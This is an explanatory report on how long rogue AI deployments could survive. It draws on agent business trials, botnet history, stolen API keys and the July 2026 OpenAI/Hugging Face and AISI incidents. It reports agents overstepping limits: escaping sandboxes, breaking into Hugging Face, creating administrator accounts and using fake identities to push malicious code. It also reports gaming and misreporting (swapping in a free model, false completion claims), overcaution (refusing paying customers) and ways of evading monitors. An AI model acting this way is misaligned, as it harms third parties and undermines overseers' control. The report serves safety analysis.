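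Bottleneck Labs put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of a simple iPhone app for 24 hours and told it to grow the business as much as possible. The agent, called Saul, made some sensible changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports a loss of $447, though the balances it lists fell by only $99.50. The company was impressed with Saul's engineering but did not let it run for a second day.

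In a longer attempt, planned to last 60 days, an agent called Tally has $100 and a target of $10,000 in revenue, and publishes its own log. It works in scheduled sessions a few times a day and remembers nothing between them except what is in its text files. By the end of its second day, it had made no sales, according to Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*. Tally also noted in the log that a session that has stopped can't report that it has stopped, which is a basic problem for any unattended agent. A company would have a second system alert staff. A rogue agent could set up the second system, but that system would need upkeep too.

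### The AI Village

The AI Village has run for much longer than any of these businesses. Since 1 April 2025, a group of AI agents has worked together every weekday on open-ended goals, such as organising a park clean-up or selling merchandise. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they all share a group chat. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight hours a day, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

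The AI Village's organisers choose most of the goals and replace them every few weeks. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the agents pursued 16 goals of 20 to 80 hours each in the first nine months, and the Village used 19 different models. So although the Village has lasted about 20 months, none of its goals has required an agent to keep one thing running for that long.

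In autumn 2025, the agents spent 11 days trying to build a popular daily puzzle game. They spent most of it on deployment bugs and login problems, according to a summary on AI Digest's website, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and which may contain errors. A model moving to a new server would face similar problems. Gemini 3 Pro met a goal of emptying its inbox by archiving every email at once. An agent that did this with its own account would also archive the warnings about failed payments.

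Better models have not improved every result. A May 2026 AI Village post is titled "More capable AI, less money raised", and its subtitle suggests that having human donors helps. Asterisk fairly compares the Village to a field site rather than a controlled experiment. The Village's goals, models and working hours all change, so it can show what kinds of mistakes agents make but not how often they would miss a bill.

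### What people did behind the scenes

In all these trials, people had already done much of the upkeep that a rogue deployment would have to do for itself.

| Trial | How long it ran | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | About a month | The shop, computing, and help with ordering and restocking |
| AI Village | 20 to 80 hours per goal in 2025 | Computers, Google accounts, computing and most of the goals |
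| Make Me a Million-Bench | 77 hours | $1,000 per business, bank account, debit card, card payments, web hosting and email |
| Saul | 24 hours | A working app, a computer, $350 in two accounts and unlimited tokens |
| Tally | 60 days planned | A prepaid card and accounts that an AI can't legally open |

Andon Labs has been open about this help. Its staff restock the vending machines and assist with orders for a fee when an agent asks, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The company also signed the lease for the Stockholm café before handing the café to Mona. This help is reasonable in a test of business sense, but it spares the agents the identity checks and account applications that might stop a rogue model before it had any customers.

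None of the agents in the table paid for its computing from its earnings, so the results look better than they are. Saul's model read 320.7 million tokens in 24 hours. At an assumed price of $1 per million, that would have cost about $320, more than three times the fall in its listed balances. Andon Labs' 15 businesses took in a total of $825.91, enough to rent eight H100s at Jarvislabs' price for about 30 of the 77 hours, with nothing left for advertising.

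Vending-Bench 2 simulates this bill by charging the agent $100 for every million tokens it produces, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. A typical run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, so if the charge applies to all of them, it comes to $6,000 to $10,000 a year, compared with $730 for the machine's location. The leading models can evidently cover that in a simulation where the machine already has customers. The 15 online businesses had to find their customers first, and all 12 of their sales came through paid advertisements.

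Long survival can also be misleading, because somebody else may be paying the agent's bills. On its second day, Tally found another AI that had been running a business in public for about 200 days and whose website still showed no revenue. If that is accurate, the agent has run longer than any business in the table without earning anything, presumably because a person covers its costs. A rogue scaffold-only agent could last the same way if its charges were small enough for the account's owner to overlook.

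### Which mistakes have faded

The collapses of early 2025, in which an agent misunderstood one event and never recovered, seem to have become rare among the best models. Andon Labs finds that its top performers use their tools at a steady rate all year. This matters for persistence because a single collapse could end a deployment even if the agent had handled everything correctly until then.

Forgetting has been harder to fix, and Luna and Fable 5.2 both had trouble with it in the second half of 2026. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) reports that agents working in a single long session also declare tasks complete when they aren't and bring back faults they fixed earlier. False reports of completion would be especially harmful in upkeep, because an agent that wrote "certificate renewed" in its notes without checking would have no reason to look again before the site went down.

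Models also still invent facts, but of a different kind. Claudius seems to have believed that the Venmo account it invented was real, whereas Neon made up dates of birth to get past a form and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Inventions like Neon's can help an agent in the short run, but they also leave false details on an account, which gives the provider a reason to close it later.

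Agents now give up in ways that look more like caution. Astra won Andon Labs' contest because it spent very little and sold nothing. It turned away paying customers because it read the rule on delivery times too strictly. Such caution might suit a well-funded deployment, but not a model that had to earn the money to keep running.

Newer models sometimes do worse than older ones at running a long operation. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on the vending simulation, partly because other agents could exploit it more easily, and Fable 5.2 scored below Opus 5. An escaped copy would keep the weaknesses of its version.

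### What success on single projects can tell us

Models have improved much faster at finishing separate pieces of work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's work. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

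The index is most useful here as evidence of whether a rogue deployment could earn money. A model that can complete four in ten freelance projects to a professional standard has work it can sell, whereas models a year earlier had almost none. It would still have to win the projects, and clients would reject more than half of what it delivered unless it learned to choose projects it was good at.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. A task with that score still counts as failed, because a person has to find and fix what falls short. Fable 5.1 made acceptable basic charts so often that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates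 it.

In one failure that closely resembles an upkeep problem, GPT-6 Astra set the token limits too low in an experiment on other models, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the models' abilities. An agent that had reached a spending limit could misread the errors in the same way and work for days on fixing something that isn't broken.

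Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the next round, in November, included stronger models, but that none of the six tested met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Models with similar benchmark scores can thus differ considerably in how much of a real job they get right.

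These results are hard to convert into a value for *p*, the chance of handling one upkeep event correctly. Renewing a certificate or paying a bill is far easier than designing a building, so a model that fails most freelance projects might still get nearly every renewal right. In that respect, the project scores underestimate *p*. But a freelance project starts with a client's brief, whereas an agent doing upkeep has to notice for itself that a payment card is about to expire, perhaps after several uneventful weeks, and act on notes from a session it no longer remembers. A broken renewal script can also go unnoticed for a month, while a client sees a bad drawing on the day it arrives.

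### Tests of server operations

Some benchmarks come closer to testing the technical side of upkeep. *AIOpsLab* (2025), by Chen, Shetty and colleagues, introduces a fault into a working cloud application and tests whether an agent can detect, locate, explain and repair it. *ITBench* (2025), by Jha and colleagues at IBM and elsewhere, uses similar incidents along with tasks in security compliance and cost management. In its first release, agents resolved about 14 per cent of the reliability incidents. The models in both studies are nearly two years old, and today's would almost certainly do much better.

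These tests measure whether an agent can repair a failure, the *r* in the previous section's formula, better than they measure *p*. Each incident begins with an existing fault and a request to deal with it. It usually ends within minutes or hours, so the agent doesn't have to stay in charge of the application until next month's bill arrives.

Measuring *p* directly would take many events. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent handles at least 99 per cent of them correctly, a researcher would need to see it handle about 300 in a row without a mistake. Showing 99.9 per cent would take about 3,000. A single deployment with 26 events a year would need more than 11 years to reach 300 and 115 years to reach 3,000. With 100 deployments running in parallel, the longer test would take about 14 months, provided that a shared fault didn't stop them all at once.

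## Software running on systems that other people maintain

The agents in those trials used machines and accounts that somebody had set up for them. A program that breaks into a company's server doesn't need that help, because the owner unknowingly does most of the upkeep. Criminals have run software this way for decades, so their experience gives some idea of how long a rogue deployment might last on hijacked machines.

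### The work that remains

An intruder on a hijacked server could lose access through routine maintenance, even if the owner suspects nothing. The owner might install an update that closes the security hole, change a password or replace the server. Even a restart can be enough, because some malware exists only in a machine's memory. Mirai, which infected about 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices at its peak in 2016, disappeared from a device when its owner restarted it. The network survived because other infected devices often found the restarted one within minutes and infected it again.

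Copies on several machines may also need to stay in contact, to share what they have learned or replace copies that have stopped. And each copy has to go unnoticed, which is harder for an AI model than for most malware. A typical malicious program takes up very little space and can sit idle for days. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from Air and colleagues' experiments fills much of an A100's memory, and the GPU draws several hundred watts while the model is working. Companies buy or rent such GPUs to use them, so somebody is likely to ask why their jobs are running slowly or failing.

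The closest criminal precedent is cryptocurrency mining on hijacked cloud accounts, which also uses a lot of computing power. The security company Sysdig estimated in 2022 that one group's mining added $53 to its victims' cloud bills for every dollar it earned. The miners paid none of that cost, but a large enough bill eventually makes someone investigate.

Air and colleagues quote a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, which gives a rough idea of how fast copies would have to multiply. If the risk of detection is the same every day, half of all copies are gone after ten days, and the average copy lasts about 14 days. A group of copies could then keep going if each one made more than one successor every two weeks, as long as they found enough vulnerable GPU servers.

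That estimate could be wrong in either direction. The median leaves out intrusions that nobody discovered, which makes detection look faster than it is. But it mostly describes human intruders on ordinary computers, and a model that kept a GPU busy might be noticed sooner.

### How long botnets have lasted

Some botnets have run for many years, and several have recovered from an organised attempt to shut them down.

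| Botnet | First seen | Attempt to shut it down | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srizbi | 2007 | In November 2008, internet providers cut off the hosting company that housed its control servers. | The operators briefly regained control about two weeks later. |
| Conficker | 2008 | From early 2009, a coalition of companies and registries took over or blocked its domain names. | Nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. |
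| GameOver Zeus | 2011 | In June 2014, police and security companies in several countries broke the links between its machines. | The original network did not recover. |
| Emotet | 2014 | In January 2021, police in eight countries seized its servers and later sent infected machines an update that removed it. | It returned in November 2021. |
| Qakbot | 2008 | In August 2023, the FBI redirected its traffic and removed it from infected machines. | Criminals were distributing a new version by December. |

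These are among the most successful botnets ever built, so they are poor evidence of how long a typical botnet lasts. Many disappear within weeks, and nobody writes about them. But these examples show that a network can run for seven years or more on machines whose owners never agreed to take part, even though individual machines may leave it much sooner.

Botnet operators also do a lot of maintenance themselves. They write new versions when antivirus companies learn to recognise the old one, rent control servers and look for new victims. Emotet came back when another group's botnet, TrickBot, installed it on machines that TrickBot already controlled. A rogue model would have to do this work itself or find criminals willing to help.

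### Shutting down a botnet through its domain names

An infected computer usually contacts a *control server* for instructions. If the malware contained the server's numerical address, the operators would lose the whole network when that server went offline. Many botnets therefore use a domain name, which the operators can point at a new server. All the infected machines then depend on that domain.

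Investigators have often used it to take a botnet away from its operators:

1. They take the malware apart to find out which domain names it contacts.
2. They get a court order, or persuade the registry, to transfer those names.
3. They point the names at a *sinkhole*, a server of their own that records each connection and sends back no harmful instructions.
4. They use the records to count the infected machines and warn the owners.

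Malware writers responded by having each infected machine calculate a fresh list of domain names every day. The operators know the formula, so they can register one name in advance and wait for the machines to contact it. Early versions of Conficker generated 250 names a day, and a later version generated 50,000, spread across more than a hundred countries' domain endings. Because the operators needed only one name to work, defenders had to register or block all of them every day for as long as the infected machines kept looking.

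Backup domain names shifted most of the upkeep onto the defenders, who could also fall behind. After Srizbi lost its control servers in 2008, the infected machines began trying names from a backup list. The security company FireEye registered several hundred of them to keep the operators out, but decided that it couldn't afford the few thousand dollars in fees to register more. The operators then registered the next names on the list and sent the machines new instructions. They briefly regained control of one of the world's largest sources of spam before their new hosting company cut them off too.

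Losing a domain would probably do less damage to a group of AI copies than to a botnet. An infected computer that gets no instructions usually does very little, so a sinkhole makes it almost harmless even if its owner never cleans it. A copy of a model could carry on alone or look for the other copies by different means, although investigators would learn its location from the sinkhole's records.

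### Attackers who let something lapse

In January 2025, the security company watchTowr published a study of *web shells*, small programs that an intruder leaves on a hacked web server to control it from a browser. Some popular web shells contained a second backdoor, hidden there by the hackers who wrote them. Whenever another hacker installed one, it secretly notified its author through a domain that the author owned. Some authors later forgot to renew these domains.

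Many of those domains had since expired. watchTowr's *Backdooring Your Backdoors* describes how the researchers collected as many web shells as they could find, searched them for unregistered domains and bought more than 40 for around $20 each. More than 4,000 live backdoors then contacted the researchers' server, which recorded the connections and sent back only an error message. Some of the backdoors were on government systems in Bangladesh, China and Nigeria, including the website of Nigeria's Federal High Court, and others were at universities. One also sent the password for its web shell.

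The people who wrote the web shells lost their hidden access when the domains lapsed, but the backdoors stayed in place. The intruders who had installed the web shells could still use them, and anyone else with $20 could have bought the same access as watchTowr. The company later passed the domains to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that runs sinkholes, because letting them expire again would have recreated the problem.

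In early 2009, the operators of the Torpig botnet lost control of their network for ten days through a similar lapse. Torpig calculated its domain names from the date, and the operators normally registered them in advance, but they had not done so for several weeks in January and February. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, bought those names and counted more than 180,000 infected machines. The operators regained control by sending a new version of Torpig through separate malware on the same computers. Without that second channel, they might have lost the network permanently.

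The operators of one version of PlugX, a spying program that spread on USB drives, seem to have abandoned it. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia took over the network address of its old control server for $7. Between 90,000 and 100,000 machines were still contacting that address every day. French police later used Sekoia's access to remove the program from infected machines.

PlugX and the web shells kept running for years after the people who released them stopped paying attention. A model on a hijacked server might also keep running after it stopped maintaining everything else, as long as the server's owner did not find it. But anyone who then acquired the domain or address that its copies used to find one another could send them false messages, unless the copies checked the sender of each message.

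### Stolen API keys

A scaffold-only agent could use somebody else's API key to call a commercial model, leaving the key's owner to pay, instead of hijacking a GPU server. Criminals already do this. Sysdig named the practice *LLMjacking* in 2024, after finding thieves who used stolen cloud credentials to reach commercial language models. It calculated that a thief who used the models as heavily as the account allowed could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. Some thieves resell the access to people who may not know or care where it comes from.

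How long a stolen key works depends mostly on how it leaked and whether anyone is looking for it. GitHub's automatic scanning can lead a provider to disable a key within minutes of its publication. Thieves also scan public code. When the security company Entro published working AWS keys as a test, someone tried to use them after 17 minutes on average.

If the automatic systems miss a key, it can keep working for years. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for passwords and keys of every kind, reported in 2025 that 70 per cent of the valid ones it had found in 2022 still worked. Keys for AI services may not last as long, particularly if a thief runs up a large bill. However, even an AI company can be slow to disable a key. In March 2025, GitGuardian warned an employee of the AI company xAI that he had published a key to some of its private models, and the key still worked almost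 two months later.

AI agents under test have also found exposed credentials that nobody had disabled. In July 2026, an agent at OpenAI found 14 credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The credentials belonged to the site's users. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agent confirmed that they let it make changes on the platform, then passed them to other agents.

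An agent with a stolen key could try to keep its spending too low to notice. At $1 per million tokens, an agent as busy as Saul, which ran the iPhone app, would add about $9,600 a month to the victim's bill. One that did a hundredth as much would add $96, which a company that spends $50,000 a month on AI might never question. But the owner could also replace the key as a routine precaution or set a spending limit, and the agent would stop even if nobody suspected it. To last, it would need a second key from a different owner and a way to keep its scaffold running until it found one.

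### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

AI developers use their own most capable models to write code and run experiments, often with the same permissions as the employee who started the agent. Such an agent already has access that an outside intruder would need to steal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, judged that agents at four of these companies couldn't make a rogue deployment highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents couldn't hide a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

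80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes an agent that ran into a very minor billing problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to complete a task by calling GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, but the account provided had run out of credit. The agent noted that the instructions asked for GPT-3.5, but also that the scoring checked only the final output. It searched the web for a free AI model and used that instead.

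The agent avoided upkeep in the same way that botnets and key thieves do, though on a small scale. Instead of renewing the lapsed dependency, it switched to a service that somebody else was paying for. It needed the free model only once, so the case provides little evidence about whether an agent could run on free services for months. But an empty account evidently stops a current model less reliably than one might expect.

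A rogue deployment that stayed inside the company would seldom need money. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access and told it to make as much money as possible, it earned nothing in any of four attempts, but a deployment on the company's own GPUs wouldn't have to earn anything. METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a rogue Claude could avoid detection, and found that the usual way of starting long cloud jobs might let an agent set up unmonitored machines. Those machines would have been enough to run about one copy of a leading model.

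Staying hidden would be much harder. According to 80,000 Hours, the agent would have to avoid serious mistakes for weeks while keeping its credentials working, creating backups, and contacting them without leaving suspicious traces in the company's network logs and billing records. If anyone became suspicious, all those records would have to agree with one another. Rein estimated that an agent taking enough actions to achieve anything significant would be caught within days, or at most weeks.

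Suppose that an internal deployment has a 10 per cent chance of discovery each day, which roughly fits his estimate. Slightly more than half of such deployments would be discovered within a week, and only about 4 per cent would last 30 days. A deployment on rented machines that faced 26 upkeep events a year, with a 95 per cent chance of handling each one correctly, would have an 89 per cent chance of lasting the month. On these assumptions, an agent that moved onto its developer's machines to avoid paying bills would be exchanging the risk of failed upkeep for a much larger risk of discovery.

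The models METR tested were also poor at judging the risk of being caught. Rein wrote down 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. Agents also disguised commands in ways that made them look more suspicious. Rein disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes. An AI agent usually writes out its reasoning, which is the equivalent of those notes, so a company can monitor it.

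METR tested models from February and March 2026. The companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw without METR disclosing it. They could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR stands by its findings.

### What ended the July 2026 incidents

Two incidents that summer provide some evidence of what stops agents already using other people's systems. In the first, models that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face. Members of METR and Redwood Research later examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a shared software store and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

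The second incident took place at AISI, which had given agents a hacking challenge and open internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to try to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code.

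In both incidents, the organisation running the test provided the computing power, so the agents never had to pay for it. Ending the OpenAI incident took several attempts.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened | Effect on the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | The agents' traffic crashed the software store. OpenAI revoked their credentials and rebuilt it. | They had internet access again by 8 July. |
| 12 | Many agents stopped running at the same time. | The attack on Hugging Face wound down over the next two days. |
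| By 16 | Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. | They lost their foothold there. |
| 19–20 | OpenAI stopped the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. | They lost access to OpenAI's internal systems. |
| 23–25 | OpenAI shut down the main model behind the attack and locked away its weights. | The model no longer ran at all. |

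Revoking credentials did not work the first time, even though the rebuild also erased the agents' messages as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and within a day new agents had found a different weakness and another way to exchange messages. OpenAI had removed the access but was still running the models on the same kind of difficult task that had led earlier agents to look for a way out.

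Agents could also reuse what earlier agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found secret keys and code in the software store and used them to create new administrator credentials. They could do this without having kept a program running there since the earlier attack. Revoking the credentials one by one would have achieved little while the agents could make new ones, so OpenAI had to rebuild the affected systems.

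Hugging Face's response was more successful. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company removed the intruders, rebuilt the machines they had entered and began replacing other secrets as a precaution, without knowing whose agents they were. The company's reconstruction, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian, 2026), covers about two and a half days inside its systems and ends on the afternoon of 13 July. Many of the agents had already stopped by then, so it is hard to say how much of the attack the company's measures cut short.

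At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once, apparently without anyone intending it. The eleven agents that seemed most important in coordinating the attack were all gone by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because they were unlikely to have run out of budget simultaneously and hadn't discussed any such deadline. If so, one unplanned event on OpenAI's computers did more damage to the group than a week of security measures. The stop is a clear example of a common-cause failure, since hundreds of agents that divided their work and shared their discoveries still depended on one company to keep them running.

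OpenAI was slow to use that power deliberately. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that they didn't need to stop the test. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI learned its agents had broken into Hugging Face only about a week after the break-in. Once OpenAI understood the connection, it blocked the test within a day and stopped running the main model within five more days. It found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

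On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team saw data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using the network to get around restrictions on GitHub, and this workaround led to its detection. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.

By then, people outside AISI had already limited the damage. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI thinks several cases only narrowly avoided worse outcomes, because they depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier. One agent had also left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which later agents found and used. AISI and GitHub had to remove this material, which could otherwise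 have outlasted the runs that produced it.

Automatic defences on outside platforms mostly slowed the agents down. Hugging Face rejected some of the OpenAI agents' early attempts to open accounts because they looked like bots, and the agents began looking for a workaround. The defences at GitHub may have had more effect. A reader who summarised AISI's technical report in a comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* attributed the failure of the Mythos 5 runs to a combination of human vigilance, platform defences and exhausted token budgets.

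A token budget is the closest thing in either incident to an ordinary upkeep dependency, because an agent stops when its budget runs out, whether or not anybody has noticed what it was doing. But the OpenAI agents showed how a group can survive the loss of a member. The agent that had started the message board met another with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and sent it a file of its notes and unfinished projects. The second agent went on to direct the work of hundreds of others. In another case, an agent looking after a shared file stopped responding. Another agent that had kept a copy announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file.

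## Whether autonomy evaluations test upkeep

An *autonomy evaluation* tests whether an AI agent can acquire resources, copy itself or operate without human help. These tests could measure how likely an agent is to handle each upkeep task correctly, which the shop trials couldn't, but so far designers have almost never required the agent to handle renewals. The agent needs accounts, money and machines, and for each of these the designer decides whether the agent must get it, a human supplies it or the task leaves it out.

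### The early tests

In 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR ran one of the first public tests of how close AI agents were to *autonomous replication and adaptation*. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues defined this as four abilities: making money, using it to get more computing power, installing the model and scaffold on new systems, and recognising when a strategy has failed and trying another. The list omits keeping the new copy running, although one of their worries was what such a system might do with years of running time.

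"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" reports tests of four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. Each agent was given 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file to phishing a student who had agreed to take part. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

Agents at the time often failed to open accounts with online services, so the researchers supplied most of what they needed. Depending on the task, an agent received an AWS account with permission to rent machines, an account for making phone calls, or an email account and a debit card. This kept failed sign-ups from spoiling every result. When agents did have to sign up for something, it usually went badly. In the phishing task, one agent applied to two web hosts with a made-up email address, although it had a real one. A security check stopped it at the first host, and at the second it kept clicking the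 wrong part of the page. Buying a domain name was one of four jobs the team used to develop the agents' web browser, but it wasn't among the 12 tasks.

One task came close to testing upkeep. The agent had to make sure that its scaffold would restart within five minutes if the server rebooted or the program crashed. An agent based on Claude scheduled a check every five minutes, but it guessed the scaffold's location incorrectly. It then tested its work by trying to stop the scaffold. The scaffold on that machine was a stand-in, but if it had been the real one, the agent would have shut itself down with no working script to restart it. Even a correct script would have had to work only once, since the run ended when the agent decided it had finished.

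Leaving out upkeep made sense in 2023. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they considered easier than surviving in the real world, so an agent that failed them almost certainly could not survive there. But agents now pass many tasks of this kind, and one that passes them all might still lose its server the first time a payment card expires.

Google DeepMind published a similar set of *self-proliferation* tasks in 2024 and tested its Gemini 1.0 models on them. The tasks included setting up an email account and installing a language model on a new server. The researchers divided each task into milestones and, when an agent got stuck, measured how much help it needed from a human expert to continue. This is more informative than a pass or fail, especially for weak agents, but each task still ended when the agent had set something up, and nobody checked later whether it still worked.

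### AISI's replication tasks

AISI sorts its RepliBench tasks into four groups: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it and persisting there. It tracked 11 of its 20 evaluations over time. The best model's success rate was below 5 per cent in early 2023, and two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025.

These tasks cover more of the upkeep table than most. They include simplified versions of passing a know-your-customer check and buying computing power from a cloud provider, but both happen at the start of a customer relationship. Buying a server doesn't show that a model can still pay for it in six months or pass a repeat identity check. Models were weaker at keeping access, which matters more for persistence than the initial purchase.

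The way researchers report success can also hide the problem. Air and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, but the measure was *pass@10*, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. An agent that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time would score 52 per cent. Pass@10 is a reasonable measure for opening an account, because an agent that one provider refuses can apply to nine others, but a poor one for upkeep, where the agent has to succeed on nearly every occasion. An agent with a 7 per cent chance of handling each upkeep event would be very unlikely to handle even two in a row.

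RepliBench also scores each skill separately, so a model could do well on every group of tasks without ever using the money from one to pay for the computer in another.

### Copying without a break-in

Researchers at Fudan University tested the copying step by itself. In a March 2025 study, 11 of 32 AI systems made a working copy of themselves without human help, including a model with only 14 billion parameters. In the group's first experiments, copying took roughly 30 steps, mostly writing code and typing ordinary commands. Air and colleagues point out that the agents already had access to the machine where the copy would run. The Fudan researchers owned the computers, so the tests included none of the six upkeep dependencies.

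SOCK, a benchmark from later in 2025, grades persistence separately from replication. It has five tasks that use ordinary command-line tools, and a model does well on persistence if its copies keep working across different computing environments. This is useful to measure because a copy that stops when its parent process ends is of little use. But the tasks concern processes and machines, and none involves paying an invoice. SOCK reports that models had trouble retaining context, the same weakness that most often caused trouble in the shop trials.

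### Tests that include the break-in

Air and colleagues' experiments combined hacking with copying, and a run counted as a success as soon as the new copy answered a request. A copy that would have crashed a minute later therefore scored the same as one that could have run for a year.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in a combined 132 runs. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, produced 12 in the 36 runs where it didn't refuse. A Qwen model with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 9 of 47 runs.

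The largest drop in that Qwen model's success rate came at a point that resembles upkeep. The model worked as two agents, one to break in and one to install the copy, so that neither would run out of context. The first agent gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of runs, but the second found the model files in only 26 per cent. Much of the drop came when one agent had to take over from the other with only a set of instructions. An agent that looks after a server for a year has to take over in the same way every time it starts a new session.

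In some runs, mostly with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. Downloading is often easier, but it adds a dependency, since any later copy made this way requires Hugging Face to still host the weights. A model whose weights were not public could not be copied this way.

The longest replication test is a simulated outbreak described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a *worm*, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and gave it a language model small enough to run on one GPU. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time. On average, it took control of about 23 machines and copied itself to about 20. The copies were five generations deep on average and seven at most.

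Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, breaks down the worm's attempts by stage. It found a weakness in about 80 per cent of attempts, exploited it in about 53 per cent of those cases, and copied itself after 88 per cent of those exploits, for an overall success rate of about 37 per cent. The copying rate was high partly because the researchers had written tools for that step. A low success rate per attempt didn't matter much, because other copies could try the same machine again.

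Guan and colleagues stress that their worm used no commercial model, so no company could cut it off by revoking a key. That removes the main dependency of a scaffold-only agent, but the worm still depended on machines with GPUs. Only those could run the model, and copies on weaker machines sent their questions to one of them. Guan and colleagues argue that losing any single machine would not stop the spread, which is true if several GPU machines are infected. Copies that all relied on one GPU machine would presumably stop making decisions when that machine's owner removed the worm, unless they could reach another.

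Seven days is long for an AI experiment, but many runs of that length would involve no upkeep. A deployment with 26 upkeep events a year faces about one every two weeks. If the events fell at random, around 60 per cent of week-long runs would contain none, and about one run in 125 would contain one if it lasted 2 hours 41 minutes, as Air and colleagues' chain across four machines did.

### Small models on cheap devices

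Zhou and Freeman conclude in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Anthropic, October 2026) that small models may be months away from spreading across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days, but the copies would have no central point where anyone could shut them all off.

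In one of the study's three main parts, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. This matters for hijacked machines because ordinary malware usually fails on a device its author didn't plan for.

In another part, the researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on 15 TV boxes, each of which cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). The researchers split the model and installed the pieces themselves, according to the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, setting up one new copy would take 71 to 150 hours, according to 虎嗅网's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026). That is roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens.

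Such a slow model would have an upkeep problem that a GPU server doesn't. Each box holds a different part of the model, so all 15 have to stay on. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each day that someone unplugs or resets any given box. The chance that all 15 keep running without interruption is then about 64 per cent over 71 hours and 39 per cent over 150 hours. Spare boxes with the same parts would help, but the model would have to find them and detect when it needed them.

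The computing power is also modest. 虎嗅网 reports that two million devices of this kind would equal only about 40 H100 GPUs. At Jarvislabs' price, renting 40 H100s would cost about $100,000 a month, so each hijacked device would save the model about five cents a month. The advantage of hijacked devices would be that there is no rental account for a provider to close.

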